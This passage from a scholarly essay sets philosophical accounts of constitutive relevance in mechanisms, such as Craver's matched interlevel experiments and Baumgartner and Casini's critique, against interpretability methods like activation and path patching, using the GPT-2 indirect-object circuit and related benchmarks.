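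A single cause that changes the phenomenon but leaves every member of C unchanged shows conclusively that C is not a constituting set. It does not show that any particular member is irrelevant, because that member might belong to another set that remains coupled to the phenomenon. To conclude that a part is not a constituent, investigators have to search for such a set and fail to find one. Claims of irrelevance are therefore inductive, like claims of relevance.

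The theory's central guarantee is also of limited practical help. If a phenomenon supervenes on its parts, the complete set of parts must be coupled to it, and no experiment is needed to establish that. Finding a smaller set that remains coupled is harder, because it requires knowing, for each part, whether some cause of the phenomenon acts on that part and on no other member of the set.

In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini admitted that they had not tried to reconstruct any actual research in terms of NDC. Şerban and Holm note that the theory's proponents leave its practical side largely open. Baumgartner and Casini nevertheless cite Şerban and Holm's work and a paper by van Eck as arguing that NDC fits scientific practice better than Craver's criterion.

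### Regularity theories

Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch avoid the problem by defining constitutive relevance in terms of regularities, or patterns in which activities occur together, instead of interventions. Roughly, a part is relevant if it is an indispensable member of a group of activities that together suffice for the phenomenon, even if other groups would also suffice. Harbecke adds a method for discovering such parts, based on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. An experimenter sets up two situations that are alike in all the phenomenon's unmeasured constituents and changes a part in only one of them. If the phenomenon changes only there, Harbecke concludes that the part is a constituent. Baumgartner and Casini object that the manipulation is still fat-handed, so even a perfectly controlled comparison cannot show whether the part constitutes the phenomenon or merely shares a cause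 with it.

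## The revised criterion of matched experiments

NDC and the regularity theories don't use Craver's two tests. In 2021 Craver and colleagues kept the experiments but changed the account of what an experimenter intervenes on. They accept that nobody can perform an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own part, but they deny that top-down experiments require one. Someone who taps a roundworm's head acts on the input to the worm's retreat. The tap comes before the worm's neurons respond, so it can be an ordinary cause of their firing. Harinen and Prychitko had already interpreted the experiments this way. Craver and colleagues turned the interpretation into a new criterion, "matched interlevel experiments" (MIE).

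### The phenomenon as a process

Craver's 2007 book pictured a mechanism as an oval for the whole system above smaller ovals for its parts. In the diagrams of experiments, one arrow entered at one level and another left at the other level, which suggested that wholes and parts act on each other. The large oval also suggested that some well-defined object always performs the phenomenon. That is false of the erosion of a riverbank, or of the scattering of sunlight that makes the sky blue. Craver and colleagues replaced the picture with a chain of events:

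ψin → φ₁ → φ₂ → … → φₙ → ψout

Here the phenomenon is the whole process, from the tap on the worm's head (ψin), through the steps in between (φ₁ to φₙ), to the worm's backward movement (ψout).

This gives Craver and colleagues an answer to Baumgartner and Gebharter, who had considered three ways one cause could change both a phenomenon and its part. Craver and colleagues add a fourth, in which the cause changes the phenomenon's input, the input changes the part a few steps later, and the part helps produce the output. No step in this sequence runs between a whole and its own part, so each can meet Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention.

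### The four conditions

MIE consists of three experimental results and a requirement that connects them. Together they are meant to be enough to establish that a part's activity φ is constitutively relevant. The worm has a sensory neuron called ALML that responds to touch, and experiments on it would satisfy the conditions as follows:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter supplies the input but prevents or inhibits φ, the output changes or fails to occur. With ALML disabled, a tap no longer makes the worm back up.
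- CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates φ, the output occurs. Current delivered to ALML makes the worm back up.
- CR2* (activation): when an experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, φ occurs too. A tap makes the worm back up, and an electrode shows ALML firing.
- Matching: the activity that the experimenter inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity recorded under CR2*, and the two occur within overlapping ranges.

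Inhibition experiments test whether φ is necessary for the input to produce the output, excitation experiments test whether φ can produce the output, and activation experiments test whether the input drives φ while the output is being produced. Scientists often describe recordings made during a behaviour as merely correlational. Craver and colleagues call this a half-truth, because the experimenter has also manipulated the input.

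That defence relies on a comparison that the wording of CR2* leaves out. A neuron that fired constantly would also be firing whenever the worm backed up. To show that the tap drives the neuron, the experimenter also has to record from it without a tap. Craver and colleagues mention such recordings only in a note, as the control condition for the activation experiment.

MIE is stricter than the 2007 criterion because it requires both inhibition and excitation to succeed, whereas Craver had required only that some change to the part change the whole. But it is looser in that it drops the condition that X be part of S. Craver and colleagues argue that this condition is trivially true of every component if S is just a name for the collection of parts involved in ψ-ing.

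### Why the experiments have to match

Suppose that a tap makes a neuron in a worm fire in an oscillating series of bursts. An experimenter then stimulates the neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses per second, and the worm turns. Nobody has shown that the bursts have any effect on the movement, since the second experiment used a steady train. Reporting that the tap activates the neuron and that activating the neuron makes the worm turn would obscure this, because "activation" would refer to a different firing pattern in each experiment.

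A mismatch can also be a matter of degree. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation of the neuron can kill it, an effect known as excitotoxicity, so its firing rate can determine whether it dies. But brushing can't kill the neuron, because the firing rates it produces are far below those that do the damage. Without Matching, the experiments would seem to show a process that leads from the brushing to the neuron's death.

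Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how far two ranges must overlap. This vagueness matters for neural networks because an experimenter can easily give a component values that no text would produce.

### Causal betweenness

MIE is a criterion for evidence of constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues also propose a theory that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, meaning that a part's activity is relevant when it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. They describe this as a form of causal mediation, a statistical term for cases in which one variable affects another partly or wholly through a third. On this theory, the three experiments are informative because each tests part of the claim that φ mediates between input and output.

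The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness in terms of probabilities in 1956. Roughly, an event B lies between A and C if

- P(C | B) > P(C | A), and
- P(C | A and B) = P(C | B).

The second condition means that once we know B has happened, learning that A happened gives us no further information about C. Salmon objected that an intermediate event can make an outcome less likely. For example, a shot may bounce off the referee's head into the goal, although a ball that hits the referee usually goes elsewhere.

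For this reason Craver and colleagues require a continuous process in which A helps to produce B, and B helps to produce C. Successful manipulation is evidence of such a process but does not constitute it. They leave open what production is, a question that is difficult to answer for mechanisms that work by inhibiting or disconnecting something. Their account covers only particular events, such as one worm's response to one tap, and they leave general claims about worms for later work.

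### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues present MIE as only a sufficient condition because they think it misses two kinds of component. The first example is the kidneys, which regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. Normally both work, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the body is under heavy strain. Each kidney therefore fails the inhibition test even though it contributes to the result. Language models contain similar redundancy, since later attention heads can sometimes make up for one that a researcher has ablated.

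The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the two pedal arms. The input is pushing the pedals, and the output is the bicycle's forward motion. The spindle meets all four conditions. The bracket passes the inhibition test, because removing it stops pedalling from moving the bicycle. But stimulating the bracket cannot move the bicycle along a flat road, and pedalling does not change the bracket, so an activation experiment would detect nothing. Craver and colleagues still regard the bracket as a component. They call it a standing condition, and say that every mechanism depends on stable structures of this kind.

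This is a change from 2007, when Craver classed the heartbeat as a background condition of word-stem completion, although, like the bracket, it is necessary for the behaviour and unaffected by the task. Baumgartner and Casini point out the discrepancy. Craver and colleagues do not give a rule that would include the bracket but exclude the heartbeat.

MIE is also not the only way to identify components, as Hodgkin and Huxley's work on sodium ions illustrated. Scientists may instead use what they know about which neurons connect to which, or the order in which events occur. Aizawa gives an example from vision research in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*. A grey patch looks darker against white than against black. In 1953 Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire more when light falls on the centre of the area they respond to, and less when it falls on the edge. A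 white surround would therefore reduce their firing. Barlow had not manipulated these cells in an animal that was seeing such a contrast, but he proposed them as the mechanism of the contrast effect because they would explain it.

### Constitution as ordinary causation

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that adopting MIE means giving up both of Craver's 2007 aims, which were to describe a relation that differs from causation and to separate components from everything else.

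If the worm's retreat is a relation between taps and movements, tapping the head does not manipulate that relation. It changes the input, and therefore the output, but movements still depend on taps in the same way. Changing the phenomenon itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain, and none of MIE's experiments involves this. The output depends on the part, which depends on the input, so the dependence is no longer mutual. Looking for components then means finding what lies on the causal path between two variables, and statisticians and computer scientists already have methods for that.

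Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches the same conclusion by examining classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The experiments that satisfy MIE establish causal mediation and don't require a further relation of constitution. Şerban does not consider this a threat to the study of mechanisms. On this view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because scientists are skilled at investigating causal structures at many scales.

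In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) objects that a model built from MIE has variables for the input, the output and the parts, but none for the mechanism as a whole. It therefore cannot represent an ion channel as part of a neuron that is itself part of the worm's mechanism for backing up. Kistler argues that if we apply the approach at every level, all that remains is a causal chain of activities at some fundamental level, which may not exist. Kistler's alternative also treats the experiments as causal, and uses them to build a small causal model for each candidate part. It then uses information about where and when the activities take place to help combine these models into one that represents both causes and constituents.

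Whether constitution is a kind of causation makes little practical difference to someone deciding which attention heads belong to a circuit, because the same heads carry information from prompt to prediction on either view. Kistler's objection matters more when researchers group heads into larger units and want to say how those units relate to the heads.

### The inability to exclude anything

The other complaint means that when a part fails one of MIE's conditions, we cannot conclude anything about its relevance, because it may be like a kidney or a bottom bracket. Craver used the bottom-up test to exclude blood flow from the mechanism of mental tasks, but MIE does not support that inference. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that MIE cannot serve the original purpose of distinguishing good constitutive explanations from bad ones.

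They consider this especially damaging in the debate over whether cognition extends beyond the brain. In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) recommend the revised criterion to both sides for locating the boundaries of cognition. But because the criterion is only a sufficient condition, it has the same bias towards extended cognition that Baumgartner and Wilutzky objected to in Kaplan's reading of the original.

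Craver and colleagues have a possible answer, because MIE is only half of their proposal. If constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, then anything that does not lie between the input and the output is not a component, and scientists may use any suitable method to show this. This answer requires "between" to have a definite meaning. Baumgartner and Casini find three possible meanings in the 2021 paper and argue that none fits the experiments.

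### Betweenness as a path

On one reading, a part is between input and output if it lies on a path of causal arrows from one to the other. Some change in the input must then change the part, and some change in the part must change the output. MIE is sufficient for this but stronger than necessary. The activation experiment establishes the arrow from input to part, and either bottom-up experiment establishes the arrow from part to output, so the other bottom-up experiment and Matching are not needed.

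A sufficient condition can be stronger than necessary and still be correct. The overstimulated neuron example is better evidence that Craver and colleagues intend something other than a sufficient condition. Brushing affects the firing rate and the firing rate affects whether the neuron dies, so firing is on a path from the hair to the neuron's death. They introduced Matching to avoid counting the firing as a component of such a process.

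### Betweenness as a process

On another reading, a part is between input and output only if some particular change in the input can carry through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose hair grows when testosterone falls below a certain threshold, but the drug can't lower it that far. Then the drug affects testosterone and testosterone affects hair growth, but no dose of the drug affects hair growth. On this reading, matching is useful because it checks that the values the input produces in the part also affect the output.

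Baumgartner and Casini then construct a case in which a part satisfies all four conditions although no change ever travels through it. Two routes lead from the input to the output, one through the part φ and the other through a second part, ω. Each of these variables is either on or off. There is also a background context, which can take three forms, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The following rules govern the system when nobody intervenes on its parts:

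- ω is on if and only if ψin is on.
- φ is on if and only if the context is δ₁, or the context is δ₃ and ψin is on.
- ψout is on if and only if the context is δ₁ and both ω and φ are on, or the context is δ₂ and φ is on, or the context is δ₃ and ω is on.

In each context φ passes a different experiment.

| Context | State of φ without intervention | What the output depends on | Experiment that φ passes |
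|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always on | ω and φ together | Inhibition: with the input on, switching φ off switches the output off. |
| δ₂ | Always off | φ alone | Excitation: switching φ on switches the output on. |
| δ₃ | Same as the input | ω alone | Activation: switching the input on switches φ on, and the output is on too. |

Matching also holds, because φ takes the same two values in every experiment. φ is therefore a component according to MIE. But the input never affects the output through φ. In δ₁ and δ₂, φ can affect the output, but the input has no effect on φ. In δ₃, the input affects φ, but φ has no effect on the output.

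A standard test from the literature on causation correctly identifies ω, not φ, as the variable that transmits the change. The experimenter blocks one route by holding its middle variable fixed, varies the input, and checks whether the output still changes. When ω is fixed, changing the input never changes the output in any of the three contexts. When φ is fixed at "off", the output still follows the input in δ₃.

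The case refutes MIE as Craver and colleagues state it, provided that "between" refers to a process. A defender could repair the criterion by requiring that all three experiments use the same context. In δ₁ and δ₂, φ fails the activation test once we include the no-input control, and in δ₃ it fails both bottom-up tests.

The repair is enough for systems with this layout. Suppose that, in one context, the output is off when the input is off, and that switching φ on directly then switches the output on. Suppose also that switching the input on switches φ on. If an experimenter switches the input on while holding ω in the state it has when the input is off, φ comes on and so does the output, so the input must have affected the output through φ.

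Craver's 2007 criterion limited both tests to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a phrase missing from the four conditions of MIE. Restoring the phrase would help only if it also required the conditions to stay the same across experiments, because all three contexts might be relevant to the request. Researchers who study networks can meet this requirement more easily, because the trained weights stay fixed and the context consists mainly of the rest of the prompt, which they can keep constant while they change the word of interest. If they record a head on one set of prompts and ablate it on a different set, they risk the error in this counterexample.

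### Betweenness as modulation

No path or process runs through the bottom bracket, because pedalling doesn't affect it. To include the bracket, Baumgartner and Casini consider a third reading of "between," which also covers any part that influences how the process runs. They compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest. A burning match starts a fire only where there is oxygen, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there. Oxygen is a separate cause of the fire, so calling it causally between the match and the fire is a contradiction.

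Craver and colleagues defend their verdict on the bracket by saying that it is part of the turning of the spindle, an event that happens between the pedalling and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between the pedalling and the movement in space and time, but not in the causal order. The friction of the tyres is involved in the same events in the same way.

The theory could avoid the contradiction by recognising two kinds of component, those that lie causally between input and output and those that are standing conditions of the process. The number of components would then grow enormously, because gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen are standing conditions for cycling and for almost everything else. Limiting the standing conditions to parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but MIE no longer refers to a system that could have parts, and Baumgartner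 and Casini argue that reintroducing one would bring back the source of the original problem.

This last step is less convincing than the rest of their critique. The original problem came from intervening on wholes, and we can use a bicycle's boundary to decide which standing conditions are eligible without intervening on the bicycle. NDC also has a parthood condition. Using an object's boundary still wouldn't help with the erosion of a riverbank, where there is no object to provide one.

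It may be simpler to give up the claim that the bracket is a component. NDC excludes the bracket, because no cause changes both the bracket and the bicycle's movement, but counts both kidneys as constituents. If Craver and colleagues also excluded the bracket, they could adopt the process reading throughout and would again agree with what Craver said about the heart. MIE would still be only a sufficient condition, since the kidneys would still fail the inhibition test.

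### Replies to the critique

Craver, Glennan and Povich do not seem to have published a reply to Baumgartner and Casini by late 2026. The closest thing is Aizawa's commentary on Kistler, published in July 2026, which considers how the three might answer the charge that their account eliminates wholes. They could say that cases like erosion are the only ones in which their account denies that there is an acting system, and that they still speak of worms that act and of higher and lower levels. Aizawa doubts that this answer is enough, because MIE would still not describe how scientists study the worms and other organisms for which Craver designed the original criterion.

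Defenders of MIE could also say that it merely states conditions that would be sufficient if met, whether or not scientists reason this way. Kistler's appeal to scientific practice would then not count against MIE. Aizawa responds that it would be unclear why philosophers of science should be interested in a test that scientists do not use.

A more modest defence treats the criterion as fallible. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, a paper on how to find the neural basis of consciousness, describes agreement between top-down and bottom-up results as a defeasible guide to constitutive relevance, one that further evidence can overturn. The counterexample with three contexts need not refute such a guide, since a rule of thumb can fail in unusual systems and still be useful. But Craver and colleagues made the stronger claim that the four conditions are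 jointly sufficient, and that claim needs at least the added requirement that the context stay the same.

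## How circuit researchers decide that a head belongs

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised criterion turns the search for components into a search for whatever lies on a causal path. Many circuit researchers describe their own work this way. In their survey of interpretability research, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define a mechanism as a causal chain from an input to an output. They cite Salmon for this definition, although Salmon distinguished the processes that make up an event from the causes that precede it.

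There are good reasons to think that causation is enough here. Researchers know a trained network's full causal graph from the start, so they only have to decide which nodes to keep in a smaller graph that explains one behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, add that we can measure and change a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for a language model, because a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under as many interventions as they like. The problem does arise in medicine, where a doctor who gives a patient one drug can't observe what another drug would have done to the same patient at the same moment.

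On this view, a head belongs to a circuit if it carries some of the prompt's effect on the answer, and there is no further question of whether the head is part of the computation.

### Mediation analysis

Vig and colleagues took their method from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, an edit to the text corresponds to the drug, and a head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

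Their main example is gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to about 13.1. Let y(text, z) be this ratio when the model reads the text with the mediator held at the value z, and let z(nurse) and z(man) be the values that the mediator takes by itself on the two prompts. There are three effects to measure:

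- **Total effect:** y(man, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1. The text changes and the mediator changes with it.
- **Natural direct effect:** y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1. The text changes, but the mediator keeps its old value.
- **Natural indirect effect:** y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1. The text stays the same, but the mediator takes the value it would have had on the other text.

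The total effect here is about 93. Researchers identify components by the indirect effect, which they measure with a form of activation patching. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all 144, and most of the important heads were in the middle layers.

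A non-zero indirect effect provides much of the evidence philosophers wanted from two separate experiments. Patching a head changes nothing if the two texts leave it in the same state, or if its state differs but the difference doesn't affect anything later in the network. An effect therefore appears only when the edit to the text changes the head's state and that change alters the prediction. The experimenter also tests both links on the same prompt.

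Mediation analysis gives the right answer in Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to MIE. The part φ has an indirect effect of zero in all three contexts, because no change in the input reaches the output through it.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output also changes every later component that reads it. A large effect therefore doesn't reveal whether the head acts on the logits itself or works through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. It measures the influence of a sender head on a chosen receiver as follows:

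1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting one, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it run normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

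Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of a later head. The queries and keys determine where that head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

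The contrasting prompt can change a component's input without changing its function. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the model picks a year that comes after the one in the prompt. Its contrasting prompts use a starting year that ends in 01. A component that normally favours years after the starting year now favours any year after 01, and the model's errors increase.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to hypotheses about any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter and feeds the contrasting input into all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay the same. The average unexplained effect measures how far it moves:

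AUE = average of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′)),

where G(x) is the network's output on the original input x, G_H(x, x′) is its output when the supposedly unimportant paths receive the contrasting input x′, and δ measures the distance between the two outputs.

They tried this on an accepted account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" likely. In a two-layer model, the paths in the simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the effect, on a scale where 0% means no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing. A revised hypothesis, which mainly added routes through other first-layer heads, explained 48.6%. The simple account included real components but left out much of how the network used them.

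### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their 2022 study was the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time, and researchers still use it as a test case. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The contrasting prompts had three different names, so none was the obvious answer.

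Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits at the last word, and for three heads this sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads had the opposite effect and lowered the score of the name they attended to.

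The researchers then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject, John. When these four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure on the inputs of the S-inhibition heads led to heads in earlier layers that detect the repeated name.

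| Kind of head | Number | Role | Experiment that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copies the remaining name to the output | Patching paths to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to | The same, with the opposite effect |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | Patching paths to the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signals that the current name has occurred before | Patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
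| Induction | 4 | Gives the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" | Patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous token | 2 | Tells the induction heads which word came before | Patching paths to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies the name when the name movers are ablated | Patching paths to the logits after ablating the name movers |

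Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They wrote prompts that reversed which name was repeated, the position of its first mention, or both, and copied only these four heads' outputs into a normal run. Reversing the name alone reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position alone reduced it to −0.99, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results roughly fit the formula 2.31P + 0.99T, where P and T are 1 for the original position and name and −1 for the reversed ones. The position term is larger, so the information these heads send to the name movers is mostly about which position to avoid.

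Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

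### Testing the circuit as a whole

Tracing paths yields a list of heads, but the list may be incomplete or include heads that do nothing. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when everything outside a given set of components is ablated.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit C to perform like the model M, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. Wang and colleagues found a difference of 0.46 and report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

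**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the full model M to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. If F measures task performance, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads, where ∖ means "without". Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. One circuit alone is faithful, but removing its heads disables it while the full model still works, so the test shows that something is missing.

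**Minimality** requires that removing any head v from the circuit C has a large effect once some set K of other heads has also been removed. For each v, there should be a K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit did badly on completeness. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. C∖K and M∖K differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must have caused the gaps. The subsets mixed heads of different kinds, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

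Every head passed the minimality test, but the test is lenient. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and putting back head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) raises it to 1.01. For the weakest heads, the largest rise that the researchers found by first removing other heads was from 0.41 to 0.45. This is about 1% of the original logit difference, in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability. Harbecke's regularity theory would be stricter, because it counts a part only if it is indispensable to a group that suffices for the phenomenon, and a circuit with a logit difference of 0.45 hardly suffices.

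Faithfulness was the least informative of the three criteria. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The simpler circuit's gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness. Faithfulness may be less informative partly because it compares two averages. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that opposite errors cancel out in such a comparison, and they calculate the distance for each input before averaging.

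None of the tests covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer gives a logit difference of −1.1, which means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The 26 heads are therefore at most the mechanism's attention heads, not all of its components.

### What later work changed

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. The faithfulness score changed considerably when the later study ablated connections instead and varied other details of the method, so the 87% depends on how the circuit was tested as well as on the circuit itself.

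Later work also clarifies which behaviour the circuit explains. The 99.3% figure is for a choice between two names. When Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let GPT-2 small produce its own answer in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, it was right 92% of the time on their version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% in another set-up. Wang and colleagues explained why the model prefers one name to the other, which is narrower than explaining how it completes the sentence correctly.

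Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of them, head 10.7, as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that already appears in the text when earlier layers are about to predict it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adopts this description and tests a new kind of graded intervention on the other heads in the published circuit.

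### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a model uses some information, but Geiger and colleagues note that it doesn't show how. To find out how, researchers compare the network with an algorithm people can understand. They use interchange interventions, which give part of the network the values it would have on another input, and check whether the matching change to the algorithm has the same result.

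Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Four of the network's neurons are meant to represent whether the second pair matches. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the network answers "false". The researchers then replace those four neurons' values with the ones from a run in which the second pair was two triangles. The network's answer changes to "true", just as the algorithm's does when "the second pair matches" is switched to true.

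Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on all of them, as they do here, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real models usually match an algorithm only approximately.

This framework partly answers Kistler's objection that a model built from MIE has no variable for anything larger than the individual parts. Here "the second pair matches" is such a variable, and a mapping connects it to the joint state of four neurons. That mapping isn't causal, because the neurons don't bring about the higher-level variable as a later event. Circuit researchers therefore need something like a separate relation of constitution when they treat several heads as a single step, but not when they ask whether one head mediates an effect.

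### Current practice

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers moved from looking at attention weights to intervening on heads. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. The same year, Michel and colleagues ablated the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of these ablations made little difference. Kadem and Zheng warn that such ablation tests assume a head's importance doesn't depend on what the other heads are doing, which is false when two heads do the same job.

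Researchers now mostly find circuits automatically, by scoring every connection and keeping those above a threshold. The *MIB* benchmark compares these methods on four tasks, including the indirect-object task, and on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated network.

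The result depends on the threshold, so the benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then calculates two scores. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is larger when a method finds components that help with the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which should be small and grows with any departure from the model's behaviour. Having both scores helps because leaving out the negative name movers, for example, can push f above 1, which improves the first score and worsens the second. The best-performing methods either estimate each connection's effect from gradients or learn which connections to keep.

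These scores rank methods but do not settle whether any particular head belongs. A researcher who wants a list of members still has to choose the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also testing the methods on a network they trained to contain a known circuit, so they can check each connection against the right answer.

According to the survey, a good explanation should also hold for a wide range of inputs, and it should explain the behaviour in question and as little else as possible. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers rarely test for either. The range of inputs matters on the indirect-object task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found automatically on prompts with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three.

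### Which of the philosophers' conditions these experiments meet

The fullest philosophical account of these methods is a chapter by Millière and Buckner, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They describe interpretability as a search for mechanistic explanations and cite Craver's 2007 book on how neuroscientists look for mechanisms at several levels, but they never mention mutual manipulability or constitutive relevance. Their account of intervention comes from Woodward, and they stress that causation runs one way, so if X causes Y, intervening on Y does not change X. Their examples from biology, such as drugs, brain stimulation and gene knockouts, are all bottom-up interventions.

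Millière and Buckner's account of representation still includes something like the top-down half of Craver's criterion. They hold that a pattern of activity represents a feature only if, among other things, it carries information about the feature and influences the model's behaviour. Activity that carries such information varies with the input, as a part must in a top-down experiment. They think that successful activation patching provides evidence that both requirements are met.

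We can compare the indirect-object study with the four conditions of MIE directly.

| Condition | Equivalent experiment on a network | In the indirect-object study |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Ablate the head, or patch in its output from a contrasting prompt | Yes, for individual heads along chosen paths |
| Excitation | Patch the head's output into a run whose prompt doesn't call for the answer, and see whether the answer appears | Only for the S-inhibition heads as a group |
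| Activation | Record the head on prompts that call for the behaviour and on prompts that don't | Attention weights on the task, and for some heads on random text |
| Matching | Use values that the head takes on real prompts | Largely met by patching |

Circuit papers nearly always include an inhibition experiment. They less often report excitation for each head, although the tools make it easy. Running the circuit alone is not a substitute for excitation, because the original prompt is still present and all the heads in the circuit work together. The experiment that made the model answer "John" does count as excitation, because setting four heads to the state they would have on a different sentence produced the answer to that sentence.

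Circuit studies often meet the activation condition only indirectly. As with the indirect effect, patching a head's output from a contrasting prompt can change the model's behavior only if that output differs between the two prompts. Setting the output to zero can change the behavior even if the output never varies, so a head that always writes the same vector can look like a component.

Circuit researchers also exclude every head whose effect is too small, which MIE doesn't justify. This treats passing the tests as necessary for membership, much as Craver did when he excluded blood flow. The cut-off can be arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues say their 2% threshold for backup heads was. Of their three tests, only the completeness test checks these exclusions, and the circuit failed it in the worst cases.

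Even with exact control over a network, researchers must still choose which prompts to compare. The prompts with three unrelated names use different names from the originals and also don't repeat a name. A head that copied any name it attended to would respond to the change of names even if it played no part in detecting the repetition. To separate the two effects for the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues had to write more prompts that changed only the names or only the repetition.

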